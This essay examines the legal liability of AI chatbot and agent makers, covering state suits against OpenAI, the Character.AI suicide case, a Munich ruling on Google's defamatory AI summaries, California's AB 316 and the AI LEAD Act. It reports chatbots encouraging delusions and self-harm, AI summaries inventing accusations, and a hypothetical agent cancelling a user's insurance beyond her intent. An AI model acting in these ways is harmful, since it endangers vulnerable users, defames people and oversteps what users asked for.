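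State governments have since brought broader cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints include claims that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. The states' claims are also unproven, but they focus more on what OpenAI told the public, so internal records of flagged conversations could matter even where nobody can prove what caused a particular death.

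### Does noticing a danger create a duty to act?

American law generally does not require people to rescue strangers. Florida makes an exception for those who take someone into custody, such as a hospital that can supervise and restrain a patient. Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had physical custody of her son.

Conway found a duty on another basis. Under Florida law, anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they are in a position to control that risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers and released the app anyway. On this reasoning, the duty begins when a company releases the product, and it applies whether or not the company runs a system to detect suicidal messages.

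Detection still affects what reasonable care requires. Before any flag, the company knows only that some users will be in danger, but after hundreds of flags on one account, it knows which user is in danger and has a way to reach him. Being able to identify and reach the person at risk are two of the conditions for requiring a warning after sale, and a golf car manufacturer struggles to meet them.

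Since a 1976 decision by the state's Supreme Court, a California therapist who concludes that a patient is seriously dangerous to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. This duty depends on the professional relationship between therapist and patient, and a chatbot company can argue that it has no such relationship with its users. That argument would be less convincing if the company's app offered characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", as Garcia alleged Character.AI's did.

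The rule on aiding and abetting, however, gives model suppliers a reason not to look for dangers, the same one hiring-software companies have. Negligence law partly corrects this, because a company can be liable for dangers it should have known about. Courts would correct it further if they treated acting promptly on a flag as evidence of care.

OpenAI has decided for itself when to alert others. In August 2025 it said that human reviewers could refer serious threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. The next month it introduced parental controls that can alert a parent if a teenager appears to be in acute distress. Such alerts are therefore feasible, but this doesn't mean the law already required them.

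State legislators are acting without waiting for the courts. By June 2026, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted limits on companion chatbots, and at least seven had restricted how chatbots interact with minors, according to MLex (2026).

### "Users can check for themselves"

A German court has rejected Google's attempt to leave the checking of its AI summaries to users. In January 2026 someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word Google's own search box had suggested. The AI summary above the results began with "Yes". It described the business as known for dubious practices and subscription traps, and linked it to unrelated companies. One of the summary's sources was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

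The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form. They filled it in. On 10 February a search produced a similar summary. On 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries no longer contained the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

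On 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google to stop making most of the statements. German law normally holds a search engine responsible for other people's pages only after someone has pointed out an obvious violation. The judges decided that this protection did not cover the AI summaries, because Google's system had composed new statements that were not on any of the linked pages. Only Google could influence the system and its algorithms, and it could check a summary against its sources.

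Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges accepted that users might be able to check. But the chance that further research will expose a false statement does not normally excuse whoever made it, and German courts already apply this principle to newspapers whose readers see only the headline. The summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if users had to check every link.

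Another reason to reject Google's argument is that the falsehood hurt the publishers, not the searchers who could check it. A searcher who decides not to buy a book loses very little by believing a false accusation, so she has no reason to investigate it. The publishers had checked and told Google, but the summary came back eight days later.

The judges considered whether Google should have to check a summary only after receiving a complaint, but they did not need to decide, since Google had received one and still had not compared the summary with its sources. They would not limit the duty to obvious violations, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusations and such a limit would have left the publishers with nobody to sue.

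The decision is only an interim injunction, which requires no proof of fault and awards no damages, and the judges refused to ban two of the statements. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026). *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno) explains that other German courts have reached related results under different laws, and that one of those cases can go to the Federal Court of Justice.

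Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, estimates 16,000 wrong AI search summaries a second from an error rate of about 10% and 5 trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, and most errors harm nobody. Even so, no company could have people read every summary. It could use software to check whether the linked pages support an accusation against a named person or business, and leave the accusation out if they do not.

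### Who answers for an agent

An AI agent can take actions as well as write text. If it buys a ticket, cancels a contract or sends an email, its developer has another possible excuse, that the software acted on its own. Air Canada used an early version of this excuse after its chatbot promised a customer a discount. According to Schneier, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

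California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still argue that the AI did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly to blame. A court therefore still has to divide responsibility between the developer, the deployer and the user.

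Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, takes a similar view of agents. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that at a Reuters conference on 25 September 2026, Ferguson said he would resist talk of agents that "break loose" with wills of their own. He said that where companies had described systems escaping human control, the records later showed the systems carrying out somebody's instructions. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026) likewise reports that he holds people accountable, not their tools. His remarks created no rule.

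Ferguson's principle leaves open whose instruction counts. Reuters took him to mean the developers who instruct agents, while Hennis applies the principle to the companies that deploy them. In Hennis's example, a sales team tells an agent to merge duplicate customer records, and it merges two that were not duplicates. The developer is responsible for the faulty merge, and the sales team is responsible for giving the agent free access without a review step.

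When a consumer uses an agent, no expert reviews its actions before they take effect. Suppose she tells it to cancel the subscriptions she doesn't use, and it cancels her home insurance because she has never made a claim. She gave the instruction, but the developer decided whether the agent would ask before cancelling anything important, and the developer probably holds the records that show why the agent chose the insurance. Holding her responsible because she gave the instruction would put the burden on the person who knew least about how the agent would interpret it.

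Ferguson has also been wary of blaming developers for their customers' conduct. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *A view from DC* that Ferguson objected to punishing a developer for other people's possible misuse of a general-purpose tool. The two positions are compatible, because someone who orders a fake review wants the deception, while the woman with the insurance did not want what the agent did.

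The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would go further than either. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue a developer for careless design, failure to warn, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous product. A deployer would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit developers' liability. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

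The bill would settle the argument over whether these systems are products or services, which Conway could resolve only for one app. It helps less with monitoring, because its rule for deployers mainly covers those that change or misuse a system. If a company deployed a companion chatbot as its developer intended but ignored every sign of users' distress, any liability would come mainly from other laws.

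### The case for leaving it to the app maker or the user

Many consumer apps run on another company's model, and that model's developer can reasonably argue that it should stay out of users' conversations. The app maker chooses the characters, sets the age limit, decides whether users can report a problem, and can close accounts. The developer may receive only text, with no name or age attached.

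Text can also be misleading, because a novelist, a nurse and a teenager in danger may all ask about overdoses. The people around a user often know more than the messages show. Sewell's parents saw that he had given up basketball, which no classifier could have detected from his messages.

Monitoring also raises privacy concerns. People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, and some would stop if they expected the company to call their parents or the police. An alert to the family could also endanger a teenager with a violent father.

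Surveillance on this scale would also be expensive and often wrong. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. A classifier that found all of them and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users would add about 800,000 people, and no company could responsibly send the police to the homes of all 2 million people flagged each week.

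These are good reasons not to have staff read everyone's conversations or report every flag, but much weaker reasons for doing nothing with a flag. The company's software has already examined the message, so most possible responses don't reduce the user's privacy any further. The chatbot can refuse to discuss methods, stop playing a romantic character and give the number of a crisis line. A novelist who gets this response by mistake would be only briefly annoyed.

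Alerts to parents and human review intrude more on the user, so they need stronger evidence, which repeated flags can provide. If the software wrongly flags one ordinary message in 1,000, a user who sends 3,000 ordinary messages would get about three false flags. Hundreds of flags would mean that the user really was writing about self-harm. The messages might still be for a novel, but a trained person should review them.

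Users and parents cannot supply the missing protection either, unless somebody tells them what to look for. Sewell's parents found him a therapist and took away his phone, but they did not know that the app was the problem. Sharkey points out that courts have let some claims against social media companies proceed even though users' own behaviour contributed to the harm. She also thinks that a model developer that learns its customers are using its model dangerously may have to warn people or build in safeguards.

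That is a reasonable limit for a developer that only supplies the model. The developer does not need to know who Sewell is, but it can make sure its model does not claim to be human when a user sincerely asks, and that it responds safely to talk of suicide whatever character it is playing. It can also require app makers to check ages and to report deaths and serious injuries. If three app makers report teenagers who became dependent on romantic characters, the others using the model will know only if the developer tells them.
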